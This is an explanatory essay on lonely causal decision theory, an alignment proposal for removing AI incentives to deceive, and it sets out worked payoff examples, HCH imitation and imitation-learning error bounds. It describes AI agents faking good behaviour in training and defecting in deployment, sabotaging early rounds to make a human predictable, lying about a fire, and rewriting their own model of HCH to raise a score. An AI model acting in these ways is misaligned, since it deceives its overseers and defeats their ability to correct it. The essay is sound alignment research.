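# What an AI loses by treating humans as causally unaffected by its actions

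## The rule: choosing as if no person will react

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a rule for choosing actions under which an AI treats every other agent's decisions as unaffected by its own actions. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, to remove the motive for deception. An AI gains nothing by lying to a person if it assumes, when choosing, that the lie cannot change what the person decides. But the rule also removes harmless influence. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door for it. The agent may know that the person would help, but a request only works by changing what someone decides, and the agent ignores such changes when it compares its options.

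How much an AI loses by choosing as if no person will react depends on its job. Imitating a person, answering a question, giving advice, teaching and assisting rely on people's reactions to different degrees. To sort these jobs, we need to state the rule exactly.

### Causal diagrams and ordinary causal choice

A causal diagram is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between them. Each node stands for something that can vary, such as whether a door is open, and an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with two special kinds of node, decision nodes for choices and utility nodes for the quantities the agent tries to maximize. In the door case, arrows run from the agent's decision (ask or keep silent) to the person's decision (open the door or not), from that decision to the door, and from the door to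 the agent's utility. If asking takes a little time or battery power, another arrow runs directly from the agent's decision to its utility.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the standard rule that LCDT modifies. An agent that follows it picks the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) states the rule formally. Every variable has an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and a random term. To evaluate an act, the agent deletes the equation for its own action, sets the action to that act and works out the effects, leaving the action's causes unchanged. Suppose a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers will then have more cancer, but setting the action to "smoke" does not give anybody the lesion, so a causal decision-maker ignores the part of the correlation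 that comes from the lesion.

Diagrams of this kind also show where an agent could have an incentive to control a variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and scores points for clicks. One path runs through the user's opinions, so the system may score higher by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The polite request at the door also works through a path from decision to person to utility, so a rule that removes every path through a person will remove both the request and the manipulation.

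### LCDT step by step

An LCDT agent makes a choice as follows.

1. It builds a causal diagram of its situation, as accurate as its knowledge allows, including the ways in which people react to it.
2. It tags every node that stands for an agent's decision. Its own later decisions count as well.
3. On every path from its present decision to a tagged node, it cuts the last arrow, the one that enters the tagged node.
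4. Each person's decision now lacks an input, so the agent fills the gap. It takes a fixed set of probabilities for its own action (its prior over its own action), works out how the person would respond to each possible action, and averages.
5. It picks the action with the highest expected utility in this altered diagram, and carries it out in the real world.

Step 3 removes only the last arrow, the one leading into the person's decision, so everything before that decision survives. An agent that speaks still expects the sound to reach the listener's ear, and one that moves a chair still expects the chair to be somewhere else, but it does not expect anyone to walk around the chair in response. The agent can still use any path from its action to its goal that passes through nobody's decision (an agent-free path), however long. Shimi and Hubinger call the rule myopic, a word that usually means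 caring only about the present action or its immediate score, but an LCDT agent can plan for distant results as long as no other agent's decision lies on the path. When a reader objected to the word, Shimi offered "selective myopia" instead.

The rule depends heavily on step 2. In the post's examples, the agents are already tagged. An AI that learned its world model from data would have to identify them itself, and Shimi and Hubinger concede that all the guarantees disappear if it fails. If the model represents a human as a mechanism of small parts, none of them an agent, there is nothing to tag, and LCDT would give the AI no reason to avoid deceiving that human.

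Step 4 is the least settled. The post leaves open how an agent should compute a prior over its own action, and argues that for its test problems the answer makes no difference. It does make a difference to plans that the agent would have to continue later. Suppose the agent could start building a factory today. If its prior gives a high probability to its carrying on with the work tomorrow, the first step looks worthwhile. If its prior is that it will do nothing ever again, the first step looks pointless. (The step-4 average is also a choice that other designs make differently. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which describes a method for cutting only selected paths, fills the gap with a default action.)

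The cuts exist only at the moment of choice. Between choices, an LCDT agent can hold, use and improve an accurate model in which its actions do influence others, so it need not be ignorant about people or have a false belief built into it. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger wrote that the agent should be aware that these causal chains exist but should not care about them. According to Shimi, the agent first consults its full world model to draw up the diagram for the task at hand, then makes the cuts, and then decides from the cut diagram alone. That diagram does not include the facts that would show the cuts to be artificial.

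Hubinger argues that even a clever agent that notices the rule lowers its utility would see nothing to gain from rewriting itself. The change could raise its utility only through its own later decisions, and the rule makes it treat those as unaffected by its present actions too.

A milder form of the same behaviour is already common. A system that learns from labelled examples trains on labels that somebody produced independently of its answers. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the system keeps acting as if its answer does not affect the label once it is in use, even when it does.

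### The two formulas

Write a for the agent's action, h for what the person decides, and U(a, h) for the utility that results. An ordinary causal agent picks the action that maximises

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · U(a, h)

where P(h | a) is the probability that the person does h if the agent does a. An agent that follows LCDT (a severed agent, for short) maximises

EU\*(a) = Σₕ Q(h) · U(a, h), with Q(h) = Σₐ′ π(a′) · P(h | a′)

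where π is its prior over its own action. The only change is that Q(h) has taken the place of P(h | a), and Q(h) is the same number for every action.

The second formula, expected utility with unconditional probabilities, is familiar to decision theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats it as the simpler formula, which the version with conditional probabilities generalises. It is safe when the agent's acts don't affect the states of the world. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who misapplies it when deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists "will pass" and "won't pass" as the possible states, notices that in either state she has more fun if she doesn't study, and decides not to, ignoring that studying affects whether she passes. LCDT deliberately has an agent make the same mistake,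 but only about other agents' decisions and its own later ones.

What the mistake costs depends on what U depends on.

If U depends only on the agent's own action, the probabilities drop out of both formulas and the agent loses nothing. In one of the post's test problems, for example, an agent has to produce the output that a human wants, and its score comes from comparing its output directly with the wanted one. A severed agent solves this problem as well as any other agent.

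If U depends only on what the person decides, EU\*(a) is the same for every action, so the agent's goal gives it no reason to choose one over another. The post includes a version of the same problem in which a human scores the output. In that version, the severed agent has no preference between a right answer and a wrong one, even if it knows which the human would approve. The two versions differ only in whether the answer affects the score through a person's decision.

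If U depends on both the agent's action and the person's behaviour, the agent chooses the action that would be best if the person's behaviour were a blend of their reactions to everything the agent might have done. How good that choice is depends on how far the person's actual behaviour differs from the blend. If the person's choice doesn't depend on the agent's action, Q(h) and P(h | a) are equal and the agent loses nothing by following the rule.

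### The door in numbers

In this example, an open door is worth 1 to the agent, a closed door is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.01. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.05 if it stays silent. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.5 to each of these two options.

The ordinary agent values asking at 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 and silence at 0.05, so it asks. The severed agent puts the chance of an open door at 0.475, the average of 0.9 and 0.05, whether or not it asks. It therefore values asking at 0.465 and silence at 0.475, and stays silent to save 0.01. Since silence is really worth 0.05, it forgoes 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.84.

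The agent would still choose silence under a different prior. If it were certain that it would ask, it would put the chance of an open door at 0.9, and silence would score 0.90 against 0.89 for asking. When the agent's own penalties and the person's contribution are added together, as they are here, changing the prior shifts both totals equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

The prior starts to matter when the agent's action and the person's response interact in the payoff. Suppose the agent has to reach the next room. It can walk up to the door, which is worth 1 if the person opens it and 0 otherwise, or take a longer route worth a certain 0.6. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if the agent walks up and 0.05 if it takes the longer route. With an even prior, the severed agent again puts the chance of an open door at 0.475, so it takes the longer route. If its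 prior for walking up is 0.9, it puts that chance at 0.815 and walks up, which is the right choice. It switches to walking up when that prior exceeds about 0.65. An agent that already expects to walk up may therefore keep doing so, while one that doesn't may never start, even though the person would respond to both in the same way.

The severed agent loses 0.84 in this example. It undervalues asking by 0.425 (0.465 instead of 0.89) and overvalues silence by the same amount (0.475 instead of 0.05). The loss is the sum of these two errors minus the 0.01 by which the agent prefers silence. Each error comes from the difference between how the person responds to that action and how the average person behaves. The agent would lose almost nothing with a person who would open the door nine times in ten regardless. The loss is large when people are responsive, and asking for things, advising and teaching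 are useful because people respond.

### Severed, responsive and compliance models

An agent could also make the opposite mistake and assume that people do whatever it recommends. This compliance model is easy to confuse with the severed one, since in both the agent ignores how a person would actually take its words, but the two lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the agent at the door has a third option, which is to claim falsely that there is a fire. This gets the door open with probability 0.99 and reduces the option's value by 0.02. The agent's prior gives each of the three options probability one third. The table shows the value the agent calculates for each option.

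| Option | Responsive model | Severed model | Compliance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent | 0.05 | 0.647 | 0.05 |
| Ask plainly | 0.89 | 0.637 | 0.99 |
| Claim there is a fire | 0.97 | 0.627 | 0.98 |

With a responsive model, in which what the person does depends on what the agent says, the agent tells the lie because it works better and nothing in the agent's utility counts against lying. For the agent to care about honesty, its goal would have to include it. With the severed model, the agent says nothing. With the compliance model, it asks plainly, because it calculates that a plain request is certain to succeed and persuasion can't improve on that. The compliance model keeps the link between the agent's words and the outcome but leaves out the person's judgment. This makes the agent overconfident, since one plain request in ten will fail and it has made no provision for that.

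### Why anyone would want this

The case for the rule rests on situations in which an agent does better by influencing people than by doing its job. Shimi and Hubinger built a test problem for this called Iterated Imitation. An agent plays n rounds and in each one tries to choose the same action as a human. In the first n − 1 rounds it knows what the human will do, and a match earns 1 point. In the last round a match earns 2n points. If the agent has got every earlier round wrong, the human copies its last action. Otherwise the human chooses between the two actions at random.

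An agent that plays honestly earns n − 1 points in the early rounds and then has an even chance of earning 2n more, for an expected total of 2n − 1. An agent that deliberately fails every early round earns nothing from them but is then certain to earn 2n. With ten rounds, honest play has an expected total of 19 points and sabotage earns 20. An ordinary causal agent therefore fails nine rounds on purpose to make the human's final choice predictable. A severed agent assumes its early rounds have no effect on that choice, so it matches the human whenever it can and gives up the extra point.

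Another of the post's problems is closer to the fear behind the proposal, which is that an AI with bad goals will behave well while developers are watching. The agent does not know whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its action, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating moves the agent to the next stage, and cooperating to the end earns nothing. With one stage of each kind, an agent that commits in advance to defecting with probability p can expect p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. (The post gives one third, but that answer fits the payoffs of the older puzzle it adapted.) The ordinary agent therefore looks harmless in training three times in eight. The severed agent ignores the training payoff because it depends on the overseer's decision. It counts only the deployment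 payoff, which it can best get by defecting. Since it cannot tell the stages apart, it always defects, even in front of the overseer.

In the discussion under the post, Hubinger explained that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that is never deceptive, and that making it aligned is a separate matter. He wants an agent to defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then spot a bad goal while they can still correct it, and treat good behaviour in training as evidence of how the agent will behave in deployment. The researcher Joe Collman suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it ignores the effect on its own later decisions. This didn't worry Hubinger, because the agent would do the same in training, where its developers would see it.

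Neither this argument nor the benchmarks show that anyone can train a system to follow the rule, and Hubinger himself has treated LCDT as a proof of concept. In the November 2021 comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he doubted that a final solution would look much like it, because the rule needs a definition of "agent", which is complicated to specify. In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun lists LCDT models among the possible remedies for self-fulfilling forecasts, but says they have their own problems.

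Collman also pointed out that an agent that ignores every effect running through people will accept any amount of harm to them by those routes for a tiny gain elsewhere. He asked how developers would ever find such an agent that behaves acceptably in training. Hubinger suggested choosing a goal that requires no influence over anyone, and proposed outputting whatever HCH would output. HCH is Paul Christiano's idealised process in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves.

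## Imitating people and simulating their deliberation

An agent that imitates a person has to predict what the person will do, but it doesn't have to influence what they do. Most of Shimi and Hubinger's argument that LCDT is useful depends on this.

In the simplest test problem, called Imitation, a human and an agent each choose between two actions, A and B. The agent scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The human takes A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, and the agent knows these probabilities. The causal diagram has no arrow from the agent's choice to the human's, so a severed agent has no arrow to remove. It expects a score of 1/4 from A and 3/4 from B, so it picks B, as an ordinary causal agent would.

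The agent picks B every time, although the human picks A one time in four. Over 100 rounds this earns 75 points on average, while an agent that mixed its choices in the human's own proportions would earn 62.5. An agent that maximises matches therefore copies a person's most likely action and loses the person's variety. (Mathematicians call the option with the highest value the argmax, hence the name of the Argmax HCH benchmark below.)

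All this assumes that the human chooses independently of the agent. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger describe how an imitator could cheat if the human's choices depended on it. It could give the human a simple plan, because a human following a simple plan is easier to imitate. They argue that an agent that gives no weight to later rounds would never do this. A severed agent wouldn't do it either, even though it can look ahead. The plan could make the human more predictable only if the human decided to follow it, and the agent treats that decision as fixed.

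Xu and Hubinger also give a case in which short-sightedness does not help. An imitator sees a person buying paperclips, wrongly infers that people want to acquire paperclips in general, and starts turning the universe into paperclips. LCDT would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the agent's mistaken model of the person rather than from an incentive to influence them.

### HCH: a person with unlimited help

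An AI that imitates one person can do roughly what that person can do, perhaps faster. HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is a more capable target to imitate. Christiano defined it in 2016 by imagining a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. It answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine to consult. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought HCH was the best way then available to specify precisely what a person's enlightened judgment would be, though he added that it had plenty of problems.

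Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which reviews ways to divide hard thinking among many people who each have 15 minutes, gives a small example. Someone who can't work out 351 × 5019 alone could split it up as follows.

- They ask one copy for 300 × 5019. That copy asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, gets 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700.
- They ask another copy for 50 × 5019, which comes back as 250,950.
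- They add the two results and the remaining 5,019, and answer 1,761,669.

Each copy in this tree gets one question and the answers to its own sub-questions, so no copy needs to see the whole tree. A working system would have to cap the total number of copies, and Ought describes HCH as the limiting case with no cap.

People could also split up questions that call for judgment. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Whoever gets the question about cost asks about construction, maintenance and how to weigh costs now against costs later. That last question leads to others about interest rates on debt and the returns on other uses of the money. Combining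 the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept. In HCH, Hugh makes these judgments at every level.

### Imitating HCH

Nobody can run HCH, because it needs an unlimited number of Hughs. In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger explained that the reason to imitate HCH is that the targets that might be both safe and competitive are too inefficient to run directly. His imitator would use whatever search and prediction abilities it had to find the action closest to the one HCH would produce, and its internals would look nothing like HCH. He also agreed that an agent that imitates a deceptive process will deceive people, so the target has to be honest. Hubinger tends to think HCH would be safe in this way, but Shimi is less convinced.

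The Argmax HCH benchmark replaces the human in the Imitation problem with HCH. HCH's answer doesn't depend on the agent's output, so a severed agent again has no causal link to ignore. Like an ordinary causal agent, it outputs HCH's most likely answer.

A harder version of the benchmark adds a decision at the start, when the agent can change its own algorithm and its internal model of HCH, including any of the simulated Hughs. The agent has an incentive to change the model because its score depends on whether its output matches the model's. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4. An ordinary causal agent that leaves the model alone can expect to score 3/4. If it rewrites the simulated Hughs so that they always give the same answer, it can expect to score 1. So it rewrites them, and from then on its output doesn't depend on what Hugh would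 have said.

A severed agent tags each simulated Hugh and its own later choice, so it expects the same score whether or not it rewrites anything. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an agent in this position will do nothing, because that takes the least effort. They also tried a softer rule that lets effects pass through one decision before the agent cuts them. Under that rule, the agent goes back to modifying itself.

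The same indifference that removes the agent's incentive to corrupt its model of HCH also removes its incentive to correct it, as Shimi noted in the discussion under the post. To get a severed agent to improve its model of a person, someone would have to set it a task that scores the model by something other than what that person does. The agent can still improve the model between choices, when the cuts don't apply.

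The benchmark also depends on using the agent's own model as the standard. If the standard were an answer that a real person had already written down, an ordinary agent couldn't improve its score by tampering with its model, and LCDT would add nothing on this point. For HCH, such answers exist only for whatever small, finite trees people have worked through.

### Why the simulated people must affect one another

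A severed agent cuts only the causal paths that start from its own decision. It keeps the arrows between simulated Hughs, which it needs because the first Hugh's total in the multiplication example depends on what the copies report back.

Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant, Symmetric CDT, that removes these arrows too. The agent replaces every other agent's decision with a fixed set of probabilities, which it gets by averaging over what the people earlier in the chain might have done. If its prior treats every number between one million and two million as an equally likely answer to 300 × 5019, its prediction for the final total will be spread over a range just as wide, even when it understands perfectly how Hugh does the addition. The prediction would be accurate if the prior were already concentrated on the right sub-answers, but then the agent would have solved most of the problem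 before it started.

The post describes Symmetric CDT as the version of LCDT that expects everyone else to follow LCDT too. This makes it useless for predicting HCH, because a Hugh who thought nobody would respond to him would have no reason to ask questions. LCDT avoids this problem because the agent still models people as informing and persuading one another, even though it models none of them as responding to the agent itself.

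Mistakes can also pass from one copy to another. Koen Holtman, a researcher who has designed related kinds of agent, warned in the discussion that HCH might amplify flaws in the agent's model of humans. If an answer depends on 100 simulated Hughs all being right, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time independently, all 100 will be right only about 37% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in experiments. They trained a neural network on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route between two of the 64 points on a map. A program split each question into easier ones, the current network answered those, and the program combined the answers. The network then learned to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeated with harder questions. Accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting, because one correct answer required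 several correct answers from the level below. The network still learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers.

Those puzzles are far tidier than a transit system, so the losses may not be as small there. Collman was less worried than Holtman about accumulating errors, as long as the agent's model of humans is not overconfident. He expected such a model's uncertainty to grow from level to level, so the agent would at least know when its prediction is poor.

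### Agents inside the simulation

Hubinger wants the severed agent to do more than look up a prediction. In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, he said that it could work out how to simulate HCH most efficiently and how to divide its resources among different methods. He thought this was the rule's main achievement, since it would let developers put a lot of optimisation into simulating something without making the result dangerous. (An ordinary agent with the same goal might, for example, try to get hold of more computing power so that it could simulate better.)

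Collman's most serious objection concerns this work. He assumed for the sake of argument that HCH is safe and that someone can specify an accurate model of it, which leaves the problem of computing the model's output safely and efficiently. He argued that a good simulation of people will probably contain parts that count as agents. The severed agent would then believe that it can't affect what those parts do, even though it is running them.

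He first said that the agent would think it had no influence over anything downstream of such parts. Hubinger corrected him, pointing out that the agent can still influence those things through agent-free paths. For example, the agent can change its own output to agree with HCH, even though it can't change what HCH says.

Collman accepted the correction and narrowed the objection to adjustments to the simulation. When an adjustment would affect the result both directly and through what the simulated people do, the agent will count only the direct effect, so it will usually be wrong about what the adjustment will accomplish. The table gives two invented examples, in which the total effect on the simulation's accuracy is the sum of the two.

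| Change to the simulation | Direct effect | Effect through the simulated people | True effect | Effect the severed agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the notes that copies pass on, to free memory for other calculations | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Word the sub-questions more clearly, which takes a little more computing time | −0.01 | +0.15 | +0.14 | −0.01 |

The agent makes the change that ruins its simulation and rejects the one that would improve it. It makes both choices while trying to match HCH as closely as it can, because the cuts give it the wrong estimates.

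The cuts can also leave the agent with inconsistent beliefs. In Collman's example, an agent that burns someone's kite could be 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. In a simulation, an adjustment could likewise settle some fact almost completely by an agent-free path, while the agent still assumed that the simulated people behaved as if the matter were open. Holtman pointed out that the agent would still calculate a score for every option, but conceded that the scores might be garbage.

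Hubinger called this "a real concern with LCDT". He answered that the problem arises only if the AI actually runs agents internally, and that having the goal of imitating an agent is harmless. A severed agent would try to simulate HCH by entirely non-agentic means, using calculations that predict what people would say without containing anything that counts as a person deciding. He thought this might be an advantage, since it seems much safer than creating agents inside a computer. But he acknowledged that it might be impossible to simulate an agent efficiently without creating any.

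The puzzle-solving network gives his answer some support. Christiano and colleagues used the tree of questions only to produce training examples. They note that a trained network's procedure will generally not mirror that tree, and may treat a problem as a whole. So an imitator can reproduce the answers of a branching process without running through its branches. The support is limited because a hand-written program split the questions in these experiments and no person took part, so the network had no human judgment to reproduce.

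Collman doubted that non-agentic simulation makes sense even in principle. If a simulation matches a person's output for every input in some range, and we call the person an agent because of their behaviour over that range, then the simulation behaves like an agent too. An approximate match makes little difference. One possible exception, which he didn't pursue far, is that the AI may need to simulate a person only on a narrow set of inputs, and behaviour on a narrow set might not amount to agency.

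He also didn't think it would help to describe the simulation as a group of parts that are not individually agents, because the same description fits a human being, and LCDT doesn't protect a human whom the agent models that way. This difficulty also affects Shimi's hope that a severed agent would be easier to understand than an ordinary trained network. He expected this because the agent would need an explicit causal model of HCH, which he thought would have to break a human down into finer parts to be competitive. But finer parts are less likely to be tagged as agents.

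The severed agent might also create other agents by accident. An adjustment that usually makes a calculation more useful might sometimes turn it into an agent. The severed agent would struggle to avoid such accidents because it reasons poorly about anything it might turn into an agent. Collman concluded that being indifferent to one's influence on agents and reliably avoiding their creation are "fundamentally incompatible". He suggested a numbered hierarchy of LCDT agents, in which each could take account of its effects on those with higher numbers, but he thought it probably wouldn't work.

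Hubinger traced the problem to step 2 of the rule, the tagging, where the agent would have to break its own decision down into separate computations and know which of them to label as agents. He thought every theory built on causal decision theory faced this difficulty, and hoped that finite factored sets, a newer mathematical way of representing causal structure, would help. When LCDT came up again in November 2021, Collman still could not see how to get a simulator of HCH without agents in it. He agreed that the rule removes the incentives it targets, but expected the resulting agent to be too broken to be useful.

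Tagging only the people outside the computer would let the agent judge its adjustments correctly, because it would see how they affect the simulated Hughs. But it would also see that it could raise its score by making those Hughs more predictable, which is the tampering that LCDT prevents in the Argmax HCH benchmark. The tags on the simulated people prevent this tampering but also cause the misjudgments. To avoid both problems, developers would need a way to let the agent improve its simulation but not simplify it to raise its score, and neither Hubinger nor Collman offered one.

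Collman's objection does not apply to a severed agent that makes no adjustments. If ordinary training has already produced a good predictor of HCH, the agent can output the predictor's answer without acting through a simulated person. But then, as Collman remarked, the agent is little more than a wrapper around a simulation that may be quite opaque. The predictor would do the difficult work, and developers would need another way to establish that it is safe.

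## Can an imitator be considerate without predicting reactions?

A doctor giving bad news chooses her words by thinking about how the patient will take them. A severed agent cannot choose words this way, because it treats the patient's response as fixed. But it may not need to if it can copy a doctor who does. It would then be tactful without any motive to influence the patient.

### Copying a doctor's tact

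Suppose the doctor can either state a diagnosis at once or first warn the patient that the news is bad, and pause. The patient understands the treatment plan with probability 0.8 after a warning and 0.4 without one. We subtract 0.02 for the time the warning takes. If a severed agent wants the patient to understand the plan, and its prior gives each option probability 0.5, it puts the chance of understanding at 0.6 whichever option it chooses. It values the warning at 0.58 and the immediate diagnosis at 0.60, so it gives the diagnosis without a warning.

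The same agent could instead have the goal of saying what the doctor would say. If she gives the warning nine times in ten, the warning scores 0.9 and the blunt statement 0.1, so the agent gives the warning. This calculation doesn't include the patient's reaction. The doctor learned from experience that warnings help, and the agent gets the benefit by matching her words. Tact is hard to specify, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, notes that demonstrations can capture hard-to-specify behaviour, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

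In the November 2021 discussion under *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger described a general class of agents whose goals concern only their own actions, not the consequences. To define such a goal, developers need a line between the agent and the world, which observations cross in one direction and actions in the other. Hubinger calls this line a Cartesian boundary. He said the boundary alone would not stop an agent from seeking more computing power to imitate better, but a goal defined on actions would. He cited alignment researcher Alex Turner's proof that the general tendency to seek power and resources disappears when goals are defined over an agent's actions and observations instead of states of the world. Hubinger added that some problems remain, such as agents that create other agents, and that LCDT handles these.

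In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi made a related distinction between a simulator and the person it simulates. The doctor wants her patient to cope and thinks ahead about how to help. The simulator's only goal is to predict what she would do next. That may require working through her thoughts about next month's treatment, but the simulator does not have her goals for the treatment, so if she is honest, it adds no dishonesty of its own.

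Hubinger and Shimi claim that an imitator need not choose its words to produce particular reactions in people. They don't claim that it can do without a model of those reactions. That stronger claim does hold for routine behavior. If a doctor gives every patient the same warning, an agent can learn the warning from transcripts without knowing why it helps. But a good doctor also adjusts what she says to each patient.

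### Has the foresight only moved?

AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Hubinger's proposal left the hard part of the problem unsolved. He gave the example of an AI that designs a system of tiny machines meant to have good effects over hours and days. He argued that designing such a system is far-sighted work even if every component that contributes to the design is short-sighted, just as a computer can plan ahead although its transistors contain no models of the future.

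A commenter called TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans succeed in bringing about specific distant effects must have reasoned about distant effects. Yudkowsky endorsed the reading. Turner later illustrated the point with a trip to a shop. If either of two roads might be closed, you can only be sure of arriving if you choose your route based on which one is closed. Similarly, the doctor can't use the same words with every patient, because some want every detail and others stop listening after the word "cancer". Whatever produces the right words for each patient has to work out which kind is listening.

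Hubinger agreed with Turner but said the point had nothing to do with myopia as he used the word. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had divided Yudkowsky's position into two claims, that the important problems are inherently long-term and that a short-sighted solver can't solve them. Hubinger accepted the first claim and rejected the second. His imitator would reason about distant consequences, but only to match its target. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that the foresight is then inside the target, so the target becomes the part that is dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

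Another commenter, dxu, trying to speak for Yudkowsky, argued that either the imitator is too short-sighted to capture what makes the target useful, or it captures everything and is no safer than the target. Dxu said deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so no simple filter will remove one and leave the other. Hubinger answered that he was only proposing to choose a target that doesn't deceive, not to filter out deception.

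The objection refutes the bolder claim, since an imitator of a perceptive doctor needs some way of telling patients apart. The choice of doctor also matters a lot, because a doctor who can foresee which phrase will calm a patient can also foresee which will get a consent form signed. If a surgeon always mentions the risks last and quickly because more patients then agree to the operation, an agent that imitates him will do the same, even though it doesn't care whether anyone agrees. Still, the agent has no reason to go beyond the surgeon's habits, whereas an AI that tried to maximise signatures would look for methods he had never thought of.

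### Listeners the doctor never met

An imitator scores well by matching its target, even when the target is wrong. If the doctor talks down to teenagers, a perfect imitator of her will too. The transcripts may also contain no teenagers, which would leave the imitator nothing to match. *Physical AI* points out that a low error on demonstrations doesn't guarantee success in use, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the learner meets.

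Shimi answers that simulating a process is more powerful than imitating recorded behaviour, because a simulator can model processes that nobody has observed, including ideal ones. Developers could ask it what the doctor would say to a teenager, or what she would say after a year of working with teenagers. The doctor also has ways of dealing with unfamiliar patients, such as asking what they already know and watching for signs of distress, and an imitator can learn these from her conversations with other people.

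How far this can go is uncertain. Edouard Harris, another participant in the 2021 discussion, restated Hubinger's plan using the example of a trusted and clever man called Bob. If we could run a copy of Bob's brain a million times faster, we could ask him to solve our hardest problems. Since we can't copy his brain, we train a model to reproduce his behaviour and speed up the model instead. Yudkowsky replied that the imitation Bobs would be imperfect, and deadly if they did vast amounts of work. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would break even a faithful simulation, because they would break the real Bob.

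Talking to patients is much less extreme, but it still puts the imitated doctor in a position she has never been in, that of a machine whose patients know it is one. "I know how hard this is to hear" may comfort a patient who hears it from a doctor but offend one who reads it from a machine. The transcripts don't show what she would say in that position, so the imitator would have to work out how she would expect patients to react.

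The definition of the target also determines whether the agent learns from experience. If a hundred patients took offence at the phrase, a doctor who had held those conversations would stop using it. But an agent that imitates the doctor as she was when the transcripts were made would keep using it, because she did. For the agent to stop too, developers would have to define the target as the doctor after she had seen how the agent's conversations went.

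### Errors that change the conversation

Xu and Hubinger note that their short-sighted imitator is safe because a human would take only safe actions, but that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. Errors are especially troublesome in conversation. Suppose the agent says something slightly off, and the patient gives a reply that no patient ever gave the doctor. The agent must then predict what the doctor would say in a situation that the transcripts barely cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

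An imitator's actions change the cases it meets later, but ordinary supervised learning assumes that a system will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors compound, and gave a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the agent makes a mistake with probability ε at each turn while the conversation still resembles the doctor's, and never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at turn t of a conversation with H turns then spoils H − t + 1 turns. The expected number of spoiled turns is at most

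ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.55 turns in a conversation of 10, 2.1 in one of 20 and 8.2 in one of 40. If each mistake spoiled only its own turn, the figures would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

Later work was more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict a demonstrator's recorded actions. The learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. If the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. If reward accumulates at every step, that number grows only linearly, provided the demonstrator always does the same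 thing in the same situation. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did as well on long tasks as on short ones.

Doctors don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when demonstrators' choices vary, quadratic growth can be unavoidable, although it falls to linear under a condition similar to being able to recover from a bad action. The agent can recover from many bad actions in a consultation, for example by apologising for a clumsy sentence, but it can't take back a diagnosis it has revealed to the wrong relative.

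These results also assume that the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when it can't. They studied language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a form of behaviour cloning. Let ε² be the error of the best model the learner could represent, measured by how far its distribution over whole texts is from the target's. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that next-token training can produce a model with an error of about ε² times the length of the text, up to a maximum, and that the standard method fails completely in the worst cases. They found a more robust version that limits the growth to a factor of roughly the text's length, and proved that no method that adds up a separate penalty for each token can do better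 in general. One reason a learner may be unable to represent the demonstrator is that it lacks some of the demonstrator's information, as when an agent working from text imitates a doctor who can see her patient's face.

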